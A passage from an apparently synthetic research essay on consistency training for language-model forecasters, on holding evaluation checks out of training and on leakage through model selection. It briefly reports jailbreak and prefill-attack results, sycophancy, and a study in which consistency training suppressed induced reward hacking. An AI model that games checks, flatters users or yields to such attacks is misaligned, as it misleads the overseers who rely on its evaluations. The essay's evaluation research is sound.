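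The experiment used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs and more than 64 wordings of the suggestion. The suggested answer was chosen at random, so it was sometimes correct, and the model could not do well just by contradicting the user. A control model trained for as long on its own answers to plain questions.

The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate at which the model chose the wrong answer the cue favoured. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

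| Cue | Before training | Control | Trained on suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier example has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| A black square next to one option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples where good bets won and bad ones lost | 34 | 33 | 25 |
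| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average effect of the untrained cues fell by 16 points, or 37 per cent. The control accounts for 5 of those points, and the remaining 11 or so are evidence that learning to ignore suggestions helped with other cues. Varied training mattered, since the effect of the untrained cues fell by only 20 per cent when Chua and colleagues used a single wording of the suggestion.

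Transfer was weakest for arguments and absent for the order of options. Chua and colleagues suspect that order is hard because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore, and that arguments are hard because the model copies their flawed steps. If they are right, the model learned to disregard text that points to an answer, which helped wherever such text was the problem. The model also improved on "Are you sure?", but Chua and colleagues asked this only after right answers, so the test could not show whether the model had become less willing to correct wrong ones.

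All nine cues also test much the same relation, that an answer should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. The experiment shows transfer from one irrelevant change to another. Transfer from negation to conjunction would be a bigger step, because the model would have to relate the probabilities of different events.

Irpan and colleagues found that training a model on one measure of this kind of consistency can leave another almost unchanged or even worsen it. Training Gemma 3 4B to give matching answers to plain and altered prompts made its internal activations on those prompts less similar, while training it to match activations hardly improved the match between answers. Yet both methods reduced sycophancy. A measure of consistency can therefore get worse even when the behaviour the developer cares about improves, so a lack of improvement on a second measure doesn't prove that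 the model has only learned to pass the check.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer between less similar failures. They trained copies of Gemma 3 27B on sycophancy, jailbreaks, or "frustration", in which a user rejects every answer and the model starts to write as if distressed. They tested each copy on all three, and on prefill attacks, where an attacker writes the start of the model's reply to a harmful request.

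In the table, lower is better. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model, frustration is a judge's rating from 0 to 10, and the prefill column shows how much the attack increases compliance.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks that succeed | Frustration | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
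| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training on frustration made the model much easier to jailbreak. Gautam and colleagues think it learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate when a user is hard to please but not when the request is dangerous. They conclude that training against one failure also reduces others that need the same correction, but can worsen those that need the opposite one.

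The jailbreak row is harder to explain. Sycophancy fell by more than half, which Gautam and colleagues count as positive transfer, but jailbreaks succeeded as often as before. If the model didn't resist jailbreaks better on this test, better resistance can't explain the other gains. The comparison also doesn't control for the effects of fine-tuning in general, and in Chua and colleagues' experiment the control alone cut the effect of suggestions by 28 per cent.

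Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that is already stable. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied several methods to models with deliberately induced faults. The training suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour learned from narrow harmful examples), but it amplified sycophancy. They attribute the difference to how stable each behaviour is under the prompt changes used in training. Induced faults may not behave like those that arise in ordinary training, but the result fits the earlier finding that agreement training makes a model give its most common answer every time.

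### How many claims a bet can link

Dragonevskiy offers a theory of how far training on some logical relations should carry over to others. The theory sorts relations by k, the number of linked claims a bettor needs to combine to profit from a violation. Negation needs two claims, while conjunction (A, B, and "A and B") and transitivity need three.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities about three people of different heights.

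| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ann is taller than Beth | 0.9 |
| Beth is taller than Carol | 0.9 |
| Ann is taller than Carol | 0.1 |

Any two of these probabilities can be right together, so a bettor who can link only two claims can't guarantee a profit. A bettor who can link all three sells a one-dollar bet on each of the first two claims for 90 cents and buys one on the third for 10 cents. This brings in $1.70. If the first two claims are both true, the bettor pays out $2 but collects $1 on the third, which must then be true. In every other case the bettor pays out at most $1, so the profit is always at least 70 cents.

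A model can thus satisfy every relation between two claims and still badly violate one between three. Each increase in k adds possible violations and never removes any, so Dragonevskiy calls the levels a ladder. Checking every level is impractical. A computer can easily check the 190 pairs and 1,140 triples in a set of twenty claims, but checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means no known method is efficient on every large set of claims. Any real model can probably be consistent only up to some level.

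Enforcing the relations only up to some level still has some value. Dragonevskiy extends the theorem of Predd and colleagues to show that if a forecast violates the relations up to some level, moving it to the nearest forecast that satisfies those relations improves the total Brier score in every possible world. But as with full coherence, a training penalty may not produce the nearest such forecast.

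Dragonevskiy uses the ladder to predict that a model trained against bets on at most k linked claims should become more consistent on new examples of patterns up to that size, but not on larger ones. The theorem shows that passing at one level doesn't guarantee passing at the next, but this doesn't prove the prediction. Training changes parameters that affect answers at every level, so it could also improve consistency on larger patterns. The prediction is a guess about how networks generalise and needs experimental testing.

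Dragonevskiy trained only with bets on two claims. The results for new examples of negation support the prediction, apart from some loss on unfamiliar wording. The results for three claims are mixed. The average conjunction violation stayed at about 0.07, which Dragonevskiy counts as support, but it rose to 0.118 in the control, which was trained on facts alone. The bettor seems to have kept violations from rising in a pattern it never bet on, which counts against a strict version of the prediction.

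The transitivity results contradict the prediction more directly, since violations were already small and shrank further in the runs with a Brier score. Dragonevskiy suggests that the improvement depends on shared vocabulary, so betting on pairs of claims that use "higher than" also makes chains of such claims more consistent. The Brier score could also be the cause, because it taught the model some true answers, and true answers satisfy every relation. In the earlier runs without it, transitivity violations stayed around their starting value. Dragonevskiy's comparison of the Brier score with and without the bettor covers only negation and differences between formats, so it can't separate the two explanations.

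The obvious next test is to train against bets on three claims and then measure patterns that need four claims. Dragonevskiy proposes raising k in stages during training but has not yet reported doing so. The conjunction result above is also worth testing at a larger scale, since it comes from four runs of one small model.

### Relations that imply one another

Some transfer between relations is a matter of logic. Suppose a developer trains on negation and conjunction, and keeps disjunction aside as a test. Let a and b be the model's probabilities for A and B. If the model satisfies negation, it gives 1 − a to "not A" and 1 − b to "not B". The conjunction relation for those two claims then requires

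max(1 − a − b, 0) ≤ F(not A and not B) ≤ min(1 − a, 1 − b)

"A or B" is the negation of "not A and not B", so its probability must be 1 minus the quantity in the middle. Subtracting each part from 1 reverses the inequalities and gives

max(a, b) ≤ F(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

This is exactly the disjunction relation. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the probability that neither happens must lie between 0 and 0.4, so the probability of "A or B" must lie between 0.6 and 1.

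A model that has learned negation and conjunction for all claims will pass the disjunction check without learning anything else, as long as it treats "A or B" as the opposite of "neither A nor B". Passing shows that the model can apply the trained relations to compound questions in new wording, but it is weak evidence that the model's answers are consistent in ways those relations don't already require. Failing would be more informative, because it would show that what the model learned about negation or conjunction doesn't extend to these questions.

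Several of the ten relations used by Paleka and colleagues depend on one another in this way.

| Satisfied for every question | Held back as a test | Can the model still fail the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Paraphrase | No. Each paraphrase implies the other, so each probability is at most the other |
| Conjunction and and-or | Disjunction | No. And-or fixes F(A or B) from the other three probabilities |
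| Conditional | Chained conditional | No. It is the conditional relation applied twice |
| Negation | Conjunction | Yes. F(A) = F(B) = 0.4 and F(A and B) = 0.9 |
| Negation, conjunction and disjunction | And-or | Yes. F(A) = F(B) = 0.5, F(A and B) = 0.2 and F(A or B) = 0.6 |

Three of the ten relations imply the other seven. If a model satisfied the paraphrase, but-not and conditional relations for every possible question, and gave probability 1 to whatever is certain, its answers would obey the ordinary rules of probability and pass all ten checks. If a developer trained on those three and tested on the other seven, none of the test relations would be logically independent of the training relations.

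Real training covers a limited set of questions, so a model can fail even a relation implied by those it was trained on, and a pass is some evidence of how widely it applies what it learned. But seven such passes are far from seven separate pieces of evidence. A pass on and-or after training on negation, conjunction and disjunction would be more informative, because a model can satisfy all three and still fail and-or. The model in the last row does so, with F(A) + F(B) equal to 1 and F(A or B) + F(A and B) equal to 0.8.

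## Keeping evaluation checks separate from training

Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only to judge the resulting model. How much developers learn from these checks depends on how much the checks differ from those used in training, and on how often the results influence decisions about the model.

### Four levels of holding out

Suppose a developer trains a model on the negation relation, using only political questions of the form "Will X happen?" and "Will X not happen?" The evaluation checks can differ from these training questions at four levels.

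| What is new | Example | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Elections that were not in the training data | Memorised answers, lucky scores | Habits tied to the word "not" |
| Wordings | "Will X fail to happen?" | Habits tied to the word "not" | A rule for negation that doesn't help with other relations |
| Relations | Conjunctions of political events | Learning that stops at negation | Hedges and errors that satisfy every relation |
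| Subject areas | Negation in medicine | Consistency limited to politics | Errors that are consistent in every subject |

Greater consistency on new material doesn't show that a model has become more accurate. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a chart-reading model on its own majority answers, its answers also agreed with each other more often on chart types left out of training, but they were less accurate.

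A check that changes everything at once is the hardest test, but a developer can't tell from a failure which change caused it. To find out, the developer can change one level at a time. Running the same checks on the model as it was before training also helps, since an unfamiliar relation may be harder regardless of training.

### A split of the ten relations

Because some relations imply others, a developer can't just draw the evaluation relations at random. The ten forecasting relations could be split like this.

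| Use | Relations |
|---|---|
| Training | Negation, paraphrase, consequence, conjunction, disjunction |
| Comparing versions during development | And-or, but-not |
| Final test | Conditional, chained conditional, expected evidence |

A model can satisfy the five training relations and fail the rest. For example, if it gives 0.5 to both A and B, 0.6 to "A or B" and 0.4 to "B but not A", it can pass those five but misses the but-not relation by 0.3. And-or and but-not are in the same group because each largely implies the other.

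The final three all use conditional questions, such as how likely B is if A happens, which the other seven relations don't need. A model could satisfy those seven and still answer 0.5 to every conditional question. The conditional and chained conditional checks also correlated best with accuracy in the tests by Paleka and colleagues, so this split saves the most informative checks for last. But the final three are closely related, so passing all of them is weaker evidence than passing three unrelated checks, and failing them might only mean that the model handles conditional questions badly.

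The and-or and but-not relations are also training relations by the definition used here, because they influence which version the developer keeps. Only the final three are evaluation relations, and they stop being so if the developer chooses a different version after seeing the results.

### Leakage through model selection

Using a held-out check to choose between models weakens the check, even if no model trains on it. Suppose a team has 50 saved versions of a model, which fail 20 per cent of but-not checks on average. The team runs 300 of these checks on each version and keeps the version that fails the fewest.

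The versions' results differ because some versions are more consistent in general, some are better at the but-not relation in particular, and some score higher on the 300 questions by chance. Suppose these three sources of variation are independent and have standard deviations of 3, 4 and 2.3 percentage points. The total standard deviation is then about 5.5 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 versions leads the average by about 2.25 times that, or 12.4 points. Each source contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance, according to the formula for regressional Goodhart.

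| Checks given to the winner | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| The original 300 | 7.6% |
| 300 new but-not questions | 9.8% |
| A new relation that versions also fail 20% of the time on average | 16.3% |

Of the winner's 12.4-point lead, about 2 points are luck, and new questions remove only those. Another 6.5 points come from being good at one relation, which the team would discover only by testing a different relation. The remaining 3.7 points come from being more consistent in general.

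A check can also leak into training without a formal comparison. If a developer notices that a model fails on conditional questions and adds such questions to the training data, the conditional relation has influenced training.

### The statistics of reused test sets

Statisticians have studied this problem for ordinary test sets. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound. If k models are fixed before anyone sees a score, and each takes the same n independent pass-or-fail checks, the probability that any measured pass rate is wrong by more than ε is at most

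2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this equal to δ and solving gives the margin of error that covers all k models with probability 1 − δ:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The benchmark that Paleka and colleagues built for 2028 has 3,000 checks. With that many checks and a probability of 95 per cent, the margin is 2.5 percentage points for one model, 3.7 for 100 models and 4.6 for 10,000. Testing many models on the same checks therefore reduces accuracy only a little if the team chose all the models in advance.

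The bound fails when each new model depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a competition leaderboard. Suppose the test has 4,000 hidden yes/no labels. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the roughly 500 that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up their slight advantages over chance, so the combined submission should score about 61 per cent, although the contestant has learned nothing that would help on new labels. The inflation grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels.

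*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) works out how much data it takes to measure m quantities to within τ. The table leaves out constant factors.

| How the analyst chooses the measurements | Data needed |
|---|---|
| All in advance | log m / τ² |
| One after another, using new data each time | In proportion to m |
| One after another, with noise added to each reported score | √m (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2) |
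| In r rounds, using a method designed for this | r log m / τ² |

The last row suggests making decisions in a few large batches. A team that looks at its evaluation results in five rounds needs about five times as much data as one that plans everything in advance, no matter how many models it compares in each round.

A tester can also reveal less. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. For k submissions and n checks, its error grows at most as the cube root of log(kn)/n. Ignoring constants, that is 0.17 for 1,000 submissions and 3,000 checks, compared with 0.58 for √(k/n). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out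 data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that, and otherwise gets a score with noise added.

These are worst cases, and ordinary developers don't submit random guesses. When Blum and Hardt reanalysed 1,785 submissions to a real contest on the platform Kaggle, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. They suggest that analysts who check only whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect already using the Ladder. But Dwork and colleagues reported in 2014 that other Kaggle contests often showed significant overfitting, so developers can't assume they will avoid it.

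### Many questions, few relations

These results apply reasonably well to new questions on a known relation, because a tester can generate thousands of questions and sample them at random, but they apply poorly to the relations themselves, for three reasons.

There are too few relations to estimate precisely how often a model passes checks in general, over all the relations someone might use. The sample size for that estimate is the number of relations. Even if the relations were a random sample, the formula above gives a margin of error of 78 percentage points for three relations and 43 for all ten. These margins are pessimistic, but adding questions to the same relations doesn't make up for having so few relations. If a model's pass rate varies between relations with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over three relations has a standard error of about 9 points, even with a million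 questions on each.

People also pick relations because they are well known or easy to turn into questions, rather than at random, and the guarantees don't cover relations nobody thought of.

Finally, a developer can find out how to pass a consistency check without seeing any scores. In the leaderboard attack, the scores gradually reveal the hidden labels, and adding noise slows this down. With a consistency check, everyone knows what counts as passing, and the tester keeps secret which relations and wordings the test uses. A developer who learns that the test includes negation can train on negation, however noisy the scores are.

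Such a secret can leak quickly. Dwork and colleagues showed in a 2015 paper that if a developer has received k bits of information about a held-out set, the probability of a misleading result can be up to 2^k times as high as for a developer who has received none. Suppose a tester secretly chooses three of the ten relations. There are only 120 possible choices, and seven yes/no answers can distinguish 128, so a developer who picked the tests cleverly could work out the whole choice from a few rounds of pass-or-fail results.

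### Fresh checks

If held-out checks stop being effective, testers need new ones. They can draw relations at random from a pool for each test. If a developer has trained on five of ten relations, a random draw of three has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of the other five. If the developer has trained on eight, the chance falls to 53 per cent. Random selection counters narrow training only while the pool is much larger than the set of relations the developer has trained on.

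Paleka and colleagues suggest random sampling for a different purpose. Drawing a few checks at random for each question would let them use many relations with little computation, particularly in training. That would make training less narrow, but training would then use every relation in the pool.

Testers can also rotate relations, using each one to choose between models a fixed number of times before releasing it for training and replacing it with a new one. A relation that a developer has trained on can't return to the evaluation set, because later models may inherit what earlier ones learned. Rotation also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Running the old models on the new relations helps, if those models are still available.

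New checks also have to be sound. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical structure. For relations that combine several events, they scored 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200, to avoid pairing unrelated events such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A tester who keeps the old relations and changes only the questions avoids some of this work, but gets only the weakest of the four levels of protection.

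### Searching for failures

A tester can draw checks at random or look for the ones a model is most likely to fail. Fluri and colleagues compared the two approaches on Leela's ratings of rotated and reflected chess positions. To find likely failures, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies positions and favours those with the most inconsistent ratings. Leela searched 1,600 positions ahead for each rating. The table shows the share of tested positions that failed.

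| Difference between ratings | Random positions | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the search algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. That figure comes from the largest errors in the first run, where the rates were 0.09 per cent for the algorithm and 0.01 per cent for random sampling. The algorithm found fewer small errors than random sampling did, because it was searching for large ones. Its failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails in ordinary use, and testers still need a random sample to estimate that.

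Knowing how a model works can make the search much more effective. Fluri and colleagues also tested a model that judged whether legal cases involved human rights violations. Paraphrasing one randomly chosen fact in a case rarely changed the model's decision, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" decisions.

Paleka and colleagues propose training with such an adversary, a second model that writes checks it predicts the first model will fail. This might prevent the first model from exploiting a fixed list of checks, but the adversary's checks would then become training relations like any others.

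The objection is right about evaluation. Suppose a model gives inconsistent answers to 10 per cent of a large set of question groups, and an adversary can find four fifths of these failures. If training removes every failure the adversary can find, the failure rate drops to 2 per cent. That is an improvement, but the adversary now finds no failures at all. A second adversary that also finds four fifths of failures, but has unrelated blind spots, would find failures in 1.6 per cent of the groups. One built from the same model as the first, with similar instructions, would probably share its blind spots and find almost none.

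The objection is weaker as an argument against adversarial training. Training against an adversary that keeps changing its checks should produce broader consistency than training against a fixed list, even if that adversary can no longer be used for evaluation. The developer can keep a separately built adversary for evaluation and never train on what it finds.

A bigger limitation is that a model that treats every claim as an independent fair coin would defeat any adversary restricted to sound relations.

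### Where checks still find failures

Recent models still fail consistency checks, particularly when the checks link several events. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. It asked each question in a separate session.

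Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a bettor who buys those two bets and sells the third, staking a third of a dollar on each, is guaranteed about 1.1 cents.

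The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by profit or by Brier score gave a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so consistency was still a useful guide to accuracy among these models.

GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, did worse when the questions had more logical links. Adding questions about two stocks together raised its average by about 0.24 cents. Extra questions can only raise this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions. In the linked sets, a group of joint probabilities (four for two stocks, two for two days) had to add up to the probability of a single event. In the other sets, the joint events were spread out. The linked sets produced 0.10 cents more profit for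 two stocks and 0.21 cents more for two days.

Irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, had a larger effect, raising incoherence by up to a factor of ten. The largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock and when they gave a gut feeling of "around 70%". A remark like this might reasonably change a forecast, but it shouldn't make the forecasts contradict one another. The model gave the same baseline answer in all five runs 95 per cent of the time, so randomness wasn't the main cause of its inconsistency.

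When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions about the next day in a single prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. The model can evidently answer consistently when the prompt shows which questions go together. A tester who presents the whole set at once will therefore miss most of the failures that users encounter when they ask one question at a time.

These experiments covered only stock returns, and the tests of prompts used only one model. Some simpler failures are also becoming rarer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs without reasoning first, but improve drastically when they can reason and run code. Checks of basic probability rules may soon find few failures in such models, even if nobody trains on those checks.

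### One penalty for training and evaluation

Several proposals use the same measure both to train models and to judge them. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews describes penalties that a developer could report as a score or use in training. The title of the February version mentioned only regularization (adding a penalty during training), and the August title added evaluation. Andrews and Sarkar also suggest that their betting measure could serve as a reward.

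The penalties come from representation theorems, which show that behaviour follows certain rules if and only if it fits some underlying objective. For probabilities, the rule is that no bettor can guarantee a profit, and the objective is a coherent probability distribution. The penalty measures all the answers together instead of checking a list of relations, so a model that passes can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers.

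This completeness helps with measurement, but it leaves no relation to reserve for testing. Once training has reduced the penalty to zero on a set of answers, those answers satisfy the negation, conjunction and conditional relations, and every other relation that follows from the rules of probability. A tester can still use new questions, wordings and subjects, but any new relation has to involve something other than probabilities.

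Andrews's other penalties offer a way to do this, because they test choices. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on apples and pears.

| | Prices | What the model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Apples $1, pears $2 | 2 apples, 5 pears | $9 |
| Tuesday | Apples $2, pears $1 | 5 apples, 2 pears | $9 |

On Monday, the model could have bought Tuesday's basket for $9 and had money left over, so it apparently prefers Monday's. On Tuesday, it shows the opposite preference. No single set of preferences explains both choices if more is always better. One common score for such choices is the share of the budget at which the contradiction disappears, here 9/12, or 0.75. A consistent buyer scores 1.

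Another test checks whether a model's choices under uncertainty fit a single set of beliefs and preferences. A developer could train on probabilities and hold out these choices for evaluation. According to Andrews, nobody seems to have run this test on language models. A simple choice test may be too easy, however. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the score described earlier. It's also unclear how much a model's shopping choices reveal about its forecasts, so a tester would first need to measure whether the two are related.

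Andrews proposes a second model that writes new problems based on earlier results, much like the adversary that Paleka and colleagues suggest. Here too, if the second model's problems are used in training, the result has to be tested on a separate set.

### The cost of withholding checks

A developer who never trains on a good check gives up whatever the model could have learned from it. If training on the conditional relation would improve forecasts, for example, reserving it for a final test leaves the released model worse than it could have been. Users benefit from accurate forecasts whether or not anyone can still measure their accuracy.

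Some evidence suggests that training models for consistency helps. Andrews cites Betz and Richardson, who found that self-training made models' probabilities more coherent, and Qiu and others, who found that training models on a Bayesian model's predictions improved their performance on new tasks. Yuan and colleagues also improved forecasts with training that included consistency. But Qiu and others trained on demonstrations, and Yuan and colleagues trained partly on known outcomes, so neither result shows what a consistency reward would achieve alone.

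Withholding checks that follow from the training relations takes the least away from training, but these checks are also the least informative. An independent relation gives a more informative result, though withholding it may take more away from training.

A developer can reduce this conflict by using different models for measurement and release. Statisticians often test a method on held-out data and then refit it on all the data. Similarly, a developer could train several copies of a model, leaving out a different group of relations each time, and measure each copy on the group it wasn't trained on. If consistency and accuracy hold up on the omitted groups, the developer can train the final model on all ten relations. This procedure tests the training method rather than the released model, so the results apply to the released model only if adding the omitted group doesn't introduce new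 problems. Training several copies also multiplies the compute required.

Some developers withhold useful signals from training. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides models' written reasoning (their chains of thought) from automated graders during reinforcement learning. A grader with access to it might catch more mistakes. But it could also reward reasoning that merely looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful for finding out what a model is doing. Hiding the reasoning removes only the direct pressure on it, because rewards for final answers can still change how a model reasons.

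A developer has the strongest reason to keep a check out of training when someone will use its result to make an important decision, such as whether to release a model. If no decision depends on the check, the developer loses little by training on it.

### Why some known answers are still needed

A consistency check doesn't test whether answers are true, even when it is kept perfectly separate from training. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. The forecaster is perfectly coherent, so no held-out relation, new subject or adversary could expose an inconsistency. Only comparing the forecasts with what happened would show that they were wrong.

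A small set of questions with known answers is enough to catch the worst cases. Suppose a useful forecaster has a Brier score of 0.20 because it always gives probabilities of about 0.28 or 0.72 and is well calibrated. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so about 125 independent questions give an 80 per cent chance of telling the two apart. Detecting a difference of 0.01 with the same variation would take about 3,100 questions.

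A model may also have seen the outcomes of these questions in training, which would improve both its accuracy and its consistency. Andrews and Sarkar therefore used stock returns from after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, though they note that several of the other models may have learned about that period. Questions that resolve after a model's release are safest, and a tester can mix them with questions about 2028 so that the model can't easily treat the two kinds differently.

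Developers can also overuse known answers by repeatedly using them to choose among models. But new outcomes arrive every day, unlike new consistency relations, and a model can't do well on next month's questions just by having learned the rules of probability.
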